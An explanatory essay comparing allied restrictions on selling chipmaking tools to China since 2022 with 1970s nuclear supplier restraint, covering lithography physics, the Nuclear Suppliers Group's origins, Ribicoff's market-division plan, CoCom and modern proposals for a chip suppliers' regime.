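# Allied Limits on Chipmaking-Tool Sales to China since 2022 Compared with Nuclear Supplier Restraint in the 1970s

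## What was restricted, by whom and when

Supplier restraint is an exporting state's decision not to sell something it could lawfully and profitably sell. West Germany and France practised it in the 1970s when, under American pressure, they stopped offering other countries plants that can produce material for nuclear bombs. Since 2022 the Netherlands and Japan, also under American pressure, have joined the United States in limiting sales to China of chipmaking tools, the machines used to make semiconductors.

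In both cases, governments restricted particular pieces of equipment rather than the whole trade. France and West Germany went on selling nuclear reactors, and ASML, the Dutch firm that leads the market in the most important kind of chipmaking tool, still ships machines to China. Explaining why governments chose those pieces of equipment over others requires a little physics.

### The nuclear fuel cycle

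Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90%, and the same kind of plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching the level used in reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant must remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms to reach the 4% used in reactor fuel, and only about 167 more to reach the 90% used in weapons. Measured by effort rather than atoms removed, the first stage is roughly two-thirds of the job. A country that buys its reactor fuel ready-made never owns the machinery for either stage.

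The second route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A large power reactor produces 200 kilograms or more of plutonium a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. But the plutonium is inside spent fuel so radioactive that nobody can go near it unshielded. To extract it, technicians working by remote control chop up the fuel rods, dissolve them in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing.

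A country with only a reactor is still some way from a weapon. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies going in and coming out, and the plutonium stays in the spent fuel unless a reprocessing plant separates it. A country with a reprocessing plant can stockpile separated plutonium, so it needs much less time to obtain the material for a bomb once it decides to build one. Diplomats came to call enrichment and reprocessing plants "sensitive" for this reason.

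Buyers also had civilian reasons to want reprocessing and enrichment plants. Separated plutonium can be reused as reactor fuel, and in the 1970s many governments expected uranium to run short. A country with its own enrichment plant did not have to depend on other countries to enrich its reactor fuel. Sellers could not tell from an order whether the buyer wanted the plant for civilian or military use.

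### What the treaty allowed, and what India did

The main international law on nuclear sales was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It requires members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to give up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) on all nuclear material in their territory. Specialists call safeguards "full-scope" when they cover all of a country's nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones.

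In return, Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office) affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination". It also commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, or the sale of plants that do either.

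The one condition on exporters is that they may not send nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved. Exporters read this as a condition on each sale, not on all of the buyer's nuclear activities. A member could therefore equip a state outside the treaty even if inspectors had never seen its other facilities. A member could also buy a sensitive plant, run it properly under full inspection for years, and then withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice under Article X.

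American officials knew about gaps in the treaty. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of US government papers with commentary, identifies two of them. The treaty did not discourage exporters from selling sensitive technology, and its export article covered equipment but not know-how, such as plant designs. A committee of exporters had listed the goods that should trigger safeguards, but the list left out technology. France, one of the biggest potential sellers, had refused to sign the treaty.

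On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used American heavy water (a coolant and moderator that lets a reactor run on natural uranium). India had promised both countries that it would use what they supplied peacefully, and argued that it had kept its word. A month later Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well.

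India's 1974 nuclear test showed that civilian exports can end up in a bomb. But neither Canada nor the United States had sold India a reprocessing plant. Indian engineers built their own at Trombay, near Bombay. The test therefore suggested that reprocessing was the step that mattered, and that a capable country might manage it without buying a plant. George Vest, the American official who did much of the work to set up the suppliers' talks that followed, judged that the new guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop "indigenous" weapons programmes, according to the National Security Archive.

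### How light limits a chip factory

A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned mask to print the circuit's outline, an etching machine removes the material the pattern leaves exposed, and measuring machines check for errors. An advanced chip goes through these steps dozens of times. All of these machines are chipmaking tools, but lithography sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be.

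That limit is the finest half-pitch (half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next), which equals k × λ / NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the factory's skill but cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV machines put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA from about 0.93 to 1.35. Their theoretical limit is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nanometres. In practice, immersion DUV machines reach about 38 nanometres and EUV machines about 13.

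Chipmakers can get round the limit, and most of the later trouble comes from this. A factory with only immersion machines can print one layer in several passes, each slightly offset, to fit lines between lines. Each pass takes time, and every small misalignment ruins some chips. Even so, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used immersion DUV to make the processor in a 2023 Huawei phone. The industry calls this class of chip "7-nanometre", which is now a marketing label and not the size of anything on the chip. China still makes its most advanced chips with immersion DUV. Export officials therefore have a much less clear line to draw than in the nuclear case, because a chip factory without EUV still produces some good chips, though fewer and at a higher price, while a country without a reprocessing plant has no separated plutonium.

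ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors. It makes the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with a laser some 50,000 times a second. ASML spent about two decades getting this to run reliably in factories.

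In DUV lithography, ASML has two rivals, Nikon and Canon of Japan, though Canon does not sell the immersion type. Outside lithography, most of the major suppliers are American: Applied Materials and Lam Research in deposition and etching, and KLA in measurement. Tokyo Electron of Japan dominates the market for machines that coat and develop wafers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) also identifies the United States, the Netherlands and Japan as the leading countries.

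Few countries supply chipmaking tools because chipmakers prefer suppliers with a proven record, which takes years of work inside chipmakers' factories to build. A tool that breaks down or drifts out of adjustment can cost a chipmaker a great deal of money. The supply chains also cross borders. ASML's mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and its EUV light source comes from a San Diego business that it bought in 2013. That business's location in the United States matters legally, as explained below.

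China has been trying to make its own lithography machines. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese lithography production meets only about 1% of the country's needs. However, van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, cites a Korean press report that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE is mass-producing an immersion machine good enough for 10-nanometre chips. The report gave no specifications. Both claims could be true, since a firm can sell a machine long before it can supply a whole industry.

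### Why Washington treats the tools as a military matter

The United States argues that chipmaking tools make advanced chips, which are used to build supercomputers and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help a military. The fullest official statement of this argument is *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls. The bureau's concerns include better calculations for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear ones; autonomous weapons small enough to carry their own computing; and mass surveillance. The regulation also says that large AI models could process battlefield information and might help people trying to build cyber, chemical or biological weapons.

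A ban on selling advanced chips achieves little if the buyer can make its own. The bureau gave this reason for restricting chipmaking tools as well as chips when it first imposed the controls in October 2022. It also cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian research is supposed to benefit the armed forces, and Beijing's aim of a world-class military by 2049.

Each link is plausible, but the chain is longer than the nuclear one. A reprocessing plant produces plutonium, whereas an immersion DUV machine prints patterns that can serve a missile laboratory's supercomputer, a cloud company or a phone. The bureau responds that it has aimed its controls at advanced production without much disturbing ordinary trade. Beijing disagrees, and in July 2026 it denounced the American curbs as a danger to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat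 to global supply chains*).

### How American law reaches a foreign factory

A state normally controls only the exports that leave its own territory. Under extraterritorial controls, it also restricts what foreign firms export from other countries. The main American version is the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims control over foreign-made goods produced with American technology. It is a family of rules, each covering particular goods and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* says in its plain-language summary that goods made abroad with American parts or technology "may still be subject" to US export regulations.

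The version of the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security added in December 2024 can require a foreign firm to get an American licence even when no American company is involved in the sale and the machine never passes through the United States. Suppose a firm in Malaysia designs and builds an etching machine, of a type on the American control list, and sells it to a chip factory in Shanghai. The firm needs a licence if the machine's control unit contains a chip that a factory in Taiwan made using an American deposition tool.

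In practice, this restriction covers almost any modern machine, because almost all of them contain chips. The bureau presumes that every chip in the world was made with at least one American tool.

A firm based in Japan or the Netherlands can ship without the American licence. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes this exemption as a reward for countries that adopt their own controls in line with American policy. The Japanese or Dutch government may still refuse the sale.

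### Nuclear timeline

- 18 May 1974: India explodes a nuclear device.
- Early 1975: the United States brings together Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union for confidential talks on nuclear exports, the start of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.
- 27 June 1975: West Germany and Brazil sign an agreement for up to eight power reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing plants.
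- Autumn 1975: the suppliers approve guidelines that call for "restraint" in transfers of sensitive technology.
- 16 December 1976: France announces that it will authorise no further exports of reprocessing plants until further notice. Its contract with Pakistan stays in force.
- 17 June 1977: West Germany announces the same policy. Its agreement with Brazil stays in force.
- 1978: the IAEA publishes the suppliers' guidelines.

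### Chip-tool timeline

- 2019: the Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer lapse.
- 7 October 2022: the United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of the tools for making them.
- Late January 2023: the Netherlands and Japan agree to join in. Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, because details remained open.
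- 23 July 2023: Japan begins to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool.
- 1 September 2023: the Netherlands begins to require licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines.
- October 2023: the United States adds more tools to its list.
- September 2024: the Netherlands extends its licensing to two older immersion models.
- 2 December 2024: the United States widens the foreign direct product rule and puts 140 more companies on its Entity List, a register of restricted foreign buyers, by the count in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.
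- 1 April 2025: the Netherlands adds certain measuring and inspection tools.
- 2 April 2026: members of the House of Representatives introduce the MATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances it on 22 April, as recorded in AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).
- 13 April 2026: four senators introduce their version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It covers all immersion DUV machines and gives allies 150 days to match American controls before Washington applies its own to their tools.
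- July 2026: lawmakers move to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill.
- 5 December 2026: Congress is trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of that bill before the year-end recess, according to a report from Taiwan by 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

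## The view that both are supplier clubs facing the same problem

On one reading, West Germany in 1975 and the Netherlands in 2023 faced much the same problem. Each could sell equipment that few countries knew how to make to a buyer who might use it in ways that endangered the seller too. Each also had to consider whether a competitor would take the order if it refused. The nuclear exporters found a partial solution, and people who hold this view think the chip-tool countries can adopt it.

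The scholarly support for this view comes from Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. She argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when nuclear suppliers form a cartel, and that the technology spreads when suppliers compete for sales, because buyers can play them off against each other.

Chip tools look, if anything, easier to control than nuclear plants. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item (a good with both civilian and nuclear uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By contrast, many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on a single company. The tools are also hard to copy. McGuire (2025) told a congressional committee that China lagged behind the leaders in making them.

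It is harder to show that the suppliers share a harm. A new nuclear state alarms its neighbours and most of the world, but a Chinese army with better computers worries the Japanese government much more than the Dutch government, and how much each supplier worries matters a lot.

### A game between two suppliers

Economists call this a collective action problem. Every supplier would be better off if all of them held back, but each has a reason to sell. A simple game with invented numbers shows when suppliers face this problem.

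Suppliers A and B can each offer a buyer the same sensitive plant. The sale is worth 4 to a supplier that makes it alone, and 2 to each if both sell. If the buyer gets the plant from anyone, A and B both suffer a security harm, and the size of that harm matters most. If both refuse, both get 0. The table gives A's result in each case, and B's results are the same with the roles swapped. The last two columns add an outside supplier, explained below.

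| A | B | Harm of 3 | Harm of 5 | Harm of 5, weaker outsider | Harm of 5, equal outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 0 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Sells | Refrains | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refrains | Sells | −3 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Sells | Sells | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If the harm is 3, A does better by selling whatever B does. If B refrains, A gets 1 by selling and 0 by refraining. If B sells, the harm happens anyway, but A gets −1 by selling and taking some of the profit, compared with −3 by refraining. The same reasoning applies to B, so both sell and get −1, when both could have had 0 by refraining. A promise from B to refrain doesn't help, because A still does better by selling if B keeps it.

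With a harm of 5, A prefers to refrain as long as B does (0 against −1), but still sells if it expects B to sell (−3 against −5). An assurance from B is then enough if A has some reason to believe it. Regular meetings or advance notice of pending orders might give A that reason.

Assurance works if the harm is above 4, the profit from selling alone, but not if it is between 2 and 4. Below 2, the suppliers do better when both sell, so from their point of view there is no problem to solve.

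When assurance fails, someone has to change the payoffs. If the harm is 3, a penalty of slightly more than 1 on any sale makes A willing to refrain if B does, and a penalty above 2 makes A refrain whatever B does. Paying A the same amount to refrain has the same effect.

Suppliers may also disagree about the harm. Suppose supplier A puts it at 6 and supplier B puts it at 3. B will sell, so A sells too and ends up at −4. A would gain by paying B any amount below 4 to join it in refraining, and B would accept any amount above 1. On this view, A is the United States in both periods, and B is whichever ally fears the harm less and has an order to fill.

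### What an outside supplier changes

Backfilling means that a rival supplier takes the sale a restrained supplier gives up. Suppose a buyer turns to an outside supplier that has made no commitments, but only when suppliers A and B both refuse.

If the outsider's plant is poor and does only 40% of the harm, joint restraint leaves A at −2, while selling alone gives −1. A and B fear the harm as much as before, but a promise to each other is no longer enough to stop them from selling. If the outsider's plant is as good as theirs, joint restraint gives −5 and joint selling −3, so holding back loses them money. Assurance alone works only while the harm that restraint prevents is greater than the profit from selling.

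American officials have long known this. CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* quotes Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, as saying that unilateral controls are "like damming half the river". Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025) reports a complaint by the American chip industry's trade association that restrictions had pushed many customers to non-American suppliers. The association has an interest in saying so, and its complaint was about chips, not the tools that make them.

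The established sellers of lithography tools are all Dutch or Japanese, so they are already inside the arrangement. The problem is China's own tool industry, which no suppliers' club can recruit because it belongs to the buyer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a sceptical history of Cold War export controls, argues that Chinese firms are absorbing restricted technology and innovating with it. India's home-built reprocessing plant at Trombay posed the same problem in 1974.

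### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group came about

Henry Kissinger had been dismissive of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before India's test, but in early August 1974 he told his staff to go ahead with a suppliers' conference. According to the National Security Archive, he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He said any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America, so those countries should share the work. He also chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public one.

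France was the main obstacle to common rules. Before India's test, an American interagency report had warned that other exporters might ignore such rules if they thought France would undercut them. By December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, including France, and Japan had not replied. This is very close to the game with a harm of 5, where each supplier will hold back if it can count on the others to do the same.

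France had its own reasons to attend the suppliers' meetings. Kissinger's advisers believed that it wanted no new nuclear-armed state in western Europe and would not want other countries' enrichment plants to undermine its own investments. France also bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. But French officials feared being outvoted and looking like members of a "cartel" of nuclear haves.

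So in April 1975 Kissinger gave them three assurances: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. French officials had predicted that the result would be "the least common denominator", and the American negotiator George Vest agreed that such talks usually worked that way. The suppliers met in London a week after Kissinger gave the assurances.

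The suppliers accepted weaker guidelines to include France. The Verification Panel Working Group's *Discussion Paper on Safeguards and Export Controls*, an American draft written after the London meeting, would have made multinational ownership the rule for any exported enrichment or reprocessing plant. The seller's government would have helped run the plant, and exceptions would have required consultation with the other suppliers. Under the guidelines of November 1975, suppliers only had to encourage such arrangements. Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, but France refused to impose the obligations of a treaty it had not signed, and the United States stayed out of the argument to avoid isolating France.

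The provisions that survived still went beyond what the treaty required. A supplier should obtain the buyer's promise not to make nuclear explosives, insist on physical security, and supply anything on the "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards. The list now covered know-how as well as equipment. For sensitive plants, the guidelines called for "restraint", without defining it, and for consultation on difficult cases. Each government would apply the guidelines through its own policy.

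The group grew from 7 members to 14 in 1976. In September 1977 it agreed to let the IAEA publish the guidelines, which the agency did in February 1978. The State Department had been reluctant to publicize guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards, but it wanted even more to quiet talk of a secret cartel in the developing world.

As a solution to the game, the guidelines offered only assurance that other suppliers would also show restraint. They did not compensate suppliers for lost sales or penalize them for making sales. West Germany signed its agreement with Brazil two months after the first London meeting, while the talks were still under way. *International Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation* argues that the vested interests behind the collective action problem also limited every attempt to fix it.

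### Ribicoff's plan to divide the market

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut set out a plan to change the payoffs in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976. A copy of the article is among the White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement* (1976).

Ribicoff thought the suppliers' talks had achieved little because the real competition was over reactors. French and German firms offered enrichment and reprocessing plants as a "sweetener" to win reactor orders, and American firms offered cheap, reliable fuel. If the allies stopped offering these plants and helped to guarantee fuel supplies instead, they would be helping Westinghouse and General Electric, so they suspected that American non-proliferation policy was a sales strategy.

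His answer was to divide the reactor market among the suppliers, and he considered three methods. Giving each supplier a region of the world would look like imperial spheres of influence, and demand varied too much between regions. Dividing orders by type and size of reactor would not work well, because only large reactors made economic sense and there were too few categories for every supplier to have one. He preferred to guarantee each supplier a minimum number of sales. Buyers would place orders through the IAEA, stating which reactor they wanted, and the suppliers would divide the orders among themselves in batches.

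The United States would have to accept fewer reactor orders than it could fill. It had about half of the suppliers' manufacturing capacity, but Ribicoff did not expect the others to accept a formula that gave it half the orders. In 1975 countries placed eight firm orders for imported reactors, four with American companies, three with German companies and one with a Swiss company. Germany also had preliminary commitments for eight more. Orders within the United States fell from 36 in 1973 to 7 in 1975, so the industry badly needed exports. Ribicoff suggested that American firms could recover some of the loss by making components for reactors sold by others.

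If that was not enough, Ribicoff proposed that Washington threaten to cut off reactor fuel to France and West Germany, which would leave the Soviet Union as their only alternative supplier. France needed about 1.3 million units of enrichment work in 1976 just to refuel its own reactors and could do at most 400,000 itself. West Germany needed about as much and also depended on imports. The threat would be strong for the next five to ten years, though European enrichment plants would weaken it in the 1980s. Ribicoff admitted that this meant pressuring allies and asked, "At what price the alliance?"

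He also answered three objections. American antitrust law forbids competitors to divide markets, so Congress would have to approve the scheme. European firms might refuse, though many of them already had licences from Westinghouse or General Electric, or were partly owned by them. Developing countries might boycott a cartel, so he would reassure them by offering cheap fuel that suppliers could withhold only for nuclear violations, and by having the suppliers postpone reprocessing at home as well.

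The State Department did not support the plan, and the suppliers never divided the market. In terms of the game, the plan was better designed than the guidelines because it had both a payment and a penalty. But several governments would have had to ration a shrinking business among their own manufacturers, and it is hard to imagine any of them defending that to the workers affected. The plan also would not have stopped a determined buyer from assembling a plant piece by piece. Ribicoff cited one count of 127 companies in five countries that sold parts and services for reprocessing, and he thought suppliers might have to embargo those parts and services too.

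### Proposals for a chip suppliers' regime

The best-developed modern proposal came out five months before the American chip rules of October 2022. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, called for a new export-control regime of "techno-democracies", meaning democracies that produce advanced technology (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022). They presented it as a descendant of CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western embargoes on the communist bloc until 1994.

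They gave two reasons. First, the existing control groups decide by consensus, and Russia belongs to three of the four, so it can block any change. Second, the groups' mandates cover weapons and closely related goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms and dual-use technology, is explicitly not directed against any state or group of states. The allies therefore had little legal basis for restricting ordinary commercial technology to China. But they had shown that they could change their laws when they wanted to, by jointly imposing controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

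Wolf and Weinstein make the backfilling argument that unilateral controls are useful in the short term but "eventually counterproductive and ineffective". They would reward members with exemptions from most American extraterritorial controls and easier trade with one another. Companies would benefit because their competitors in allied countries would face the same rules.

The exemption that Washington gave Japanese and Dutch firms in December 2024 is the same kind of reward as Ribicoff's offer, but it requires the United States to give up less. Ribicoff would have given up American sales, whereas the exemption spares firms a penalty that the United States itself created. The MATCH Act gives allies 150 days to avoid the penalty.

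Wolf and Weinstein leave some hard questions open, such as which countries should belong and how to tell a security control from protectionism. After the chip rules were in place, Wolf again made the case for a new regime to a Senate committee in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023). Marks (2023) also wanted the United States to organise a new CoCom. SWP, a German research institute, points out that the United States had acted first, imposing the October 2022 controls without a commitment from its allies to follow.

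Others take the nuclear comparison more literally. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that chips, like enriched uranium, take enormous effort to produce, and that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count and track them more easily than algorithms. They cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model and would extend controls to the components used to make chips. If a chip corresponds to enriched uranium, a chipmaking tool corresponds to part of the enrichment plant, which suppliers stopped offering in the 1970s.

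But Hendrycks and colleagues aim these controls mainly at terrorists and "small pariah states". They expect the great powers to restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. That makes their proposal an odd precedent for limits on selling chipmaking tools to China, though they also want to stop smugglers from rerouting chips to China.

Belfield's plan is the most ambitious. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following safety rules. He thinks the producing countries would join because they share a concern about China and value their alliance with Washington. Later, he thinks, they would also want to stop a less scrupulous country from attracting AI developers by offering chips without rules. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer could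 not escape the rules by stockpiling them. The stockpiling argument is much weaker for chipmaking tools, which can run for many years.

He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown substitutes, and that it would divide countries into haves and have-nots, as the nuclear treaty did. In 2024 he wrote that a Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. The 2026 press report that SMEE is mass-producing an immersion machine, if it is right, makes that estimate look less reliable.

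### The missing treaty

The usual objection to this view is that nuclear suppliers had the backing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries had signed or were under pressure to sign. Chip-tool suppliers have no such treaty, and no country has promised not to make advanced chips.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the suppliers' restraint did not rest on the treaty, which permitted the sales they gave up. The 1975 guidelines were voluntary policies with no force in international law, and France helped write them without having joined the treaty. CoCom had no treaty either, as ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes, and it lasted for over four decades. Belfield adds that institutions can come before treaties, since the IAEA had operated for about a decade before the treaty gave it most of its work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature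 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft articles for a treaty that would let members sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but not to outsiders.

This is a good answer about legal form, but it does less to replace the inspectors that the treaty provided in practice. A nuclear supplier worried about a buyer could sell a reactor and have the IAEA monitor the fuel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that chip controls rely on someone being able to check how buyers use the goods and whether they pass them on, but provide no means of checking either. A government that doubts a Chinese chipmaker's intentions has few options between selling the machine and refusing.

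The treaty also described the danger without naming a country, which allowed rivals to agree on it. Gheorghe argues in *Market of Doom* that supplier cartels form when there are few great powers and the rivalry between them is muted, which suggests a problem for the comparison with chip controls. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the nuclear group, but Belfield thinks an AI agency would probably have to start without China, and Wolf and Weinstein want their regime partly to respond to China.

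## The view that chip-tool limits are containment of a rival

In the mid-1970s, Western governments met with the Soviet Union in London to discuss which nuclear plants no country should sell. The same governments also met in Paris, as CoCom, to decide which computers and machine tools no country should sell to the Soviet Union. The nuclear group's seven founders were the Soviet Union and six CoCom members.

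People who see the chip-tool limits as containment group them with the Cold War export controls that Western allies coordinated in Paris. Containment means keeping a rival weaker than it would otherwise be, whatever it promises to do with the goods. In their view, the nuclear suppliers wanted fewer countries to have the bomb, while the chip-tool suppliers want China to fall behind.

### Where the two cases part

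Brazil, the buyer in the biggest nuclear dispute of the 1970s, was an American ally. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020) describes how Henry Kissinger cultivated its military government as a Cold War partner. Richard Nixon told Britain's prime minister that Brazil was "the key to the future", and the American firm Westinghouse won the contract for its first nuclear power plant. Washington still refused to sell Brazil enrichment or reprocessing technology, and later tried to stop West Germany from selling it.

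On paper the Dutch and Japanese chip-tool rules apply to all buyers too, and Japan's government has carefully avoided mentioning China. American officials have been more open. Three weeks before the first American chip rules, Sullivan (2022) explained the thinking in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A lead implies a rival, and the rival Washington was worried about was China.

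Gregory Allen's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published by CSIS in October 2022, called the new policy "strangling with an intent to kill". Allen didn't disapprove, because he thought the record showed that milder measures had failed. The rules for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC support his description. They denied its existing 14-nanometre production line American equipment, including older, less advanced tools, so the aim was to push China below the level it had already reached.

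The product that suppliers fear is also different. A country either has separated plutonium or it doesn't, and a supplier can try to keep a buyer from getting any. Chips improve every year and go into almost everything, so officials who want to preserve a lead must keep revising the limits, as the Americans did in 2023 and 2024.

The two sets of limits also differ in what they offer the buyer. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up the bomb and accepted inspectors, and the treaty promised them civilian nuclear trade. Brazil refused to sign, but *Memorandum from Brazilian Foreign Minister Silveira to President Geisel* (Silveira, 1977) reports that the Carter administration, within days of taking office, offered it guaranteed reactor fuel if it postponed enrichment and reprocessing indefinitely. Silveira knew the terms and advised against accepting them. Chinese chipmakers can buy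 less advanced tools, but they cannot get an EUV machine by making promises or accepting inspections.

Moscow's role is perhaps the most telling difference between the two cases. Brazil's ambassador in Bonn relayed a *Der Spiegel* report that the Soviet Union had followed the United States in pressing West Germany to revise its agreement with Brazil. The report, summarised alongside Silveira's memorandum, is second-hand evidence, but it fits with Soviet membership of the suppliers' group. The two superpowers could both want fewer nuclear states even though they agreed on little else.

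China can hardly join an arrangement meant to restrict sales to China, but it does belong to the nuclear suppliers' group. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, notes its participation, and the same chapter opposes the use of export controls "as a tool for decoupling". China is now in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union in 1975, which was a member of the nuclear group and the target of a different arrangement.

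### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in January 1950 with no treaty, no power to impose penalties and probably no written founding agreement. Much of what outsiders knew about its procedures came from *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment.

The committee kept three lists: munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines, and had three levels. Members needed the committee's permission to sell the most sensitive items. They could sell others up to a fixed quantity, and the rest freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used them.

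A government whose firm wanted to sell an embargoed item took the request to a weekly committee meeting in Paris. Decisions had to be unanimous, so every member had a veto, but in practice mainly the United States used it. Members considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. Yet it had itself submitted 419 of the requests, partly because it led the world in computers. The United States also had the worst record of meeting the committee's deadlines, and some foreign businessmen suspected that it stalled rivals' sales to help American firms.

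A government could override a veto by declaring a national interest. One State Department official thought this had happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

During the Korean War, a parallel committee called ChinCom applied tighter restrictions to China than CoCom applied to the Soviet Union. The members dropped the extra restrictions in 1957.

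### Why the allies went along

The simplest explanation for the allies' participation in CoCom is American aid. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for cutting off aid to allies that sold embargoed goods, though no president ever did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted until 1994, so aid can't be the whole explanation.

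*Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), by Michael Mastanduno, whose *Economic Containment* is a standard history of CoCom, covers the early years. American officials wanted economic warfare, meaning an embargo broad enough to weaken the whole Soviet economy. Some in the Commerce and Defense departments were ready to coerce the allies into it, but the State Department refused and prevailed. Western European governments became more receptive after the Korean War broke out. When the alarm faded, they wanted shorter lists, and in 1954 the members cut the main embargo list from 270 items to 167. In a tacit exchange, the allies agreed to enforce the remaining controls more strictly.

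American leadership also depended on setting an example. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which Mastanduno wrote with Jennifer Lind in 2025, describes how discipline slipped during the détente of the 1970s. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some ignored the committee. This led to the worst known breach, by Toshiba Machine of Japan, which had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines but agreed to sell them after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The Soviet navy got quieter submarine propellers by using these machines with equipment from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm.

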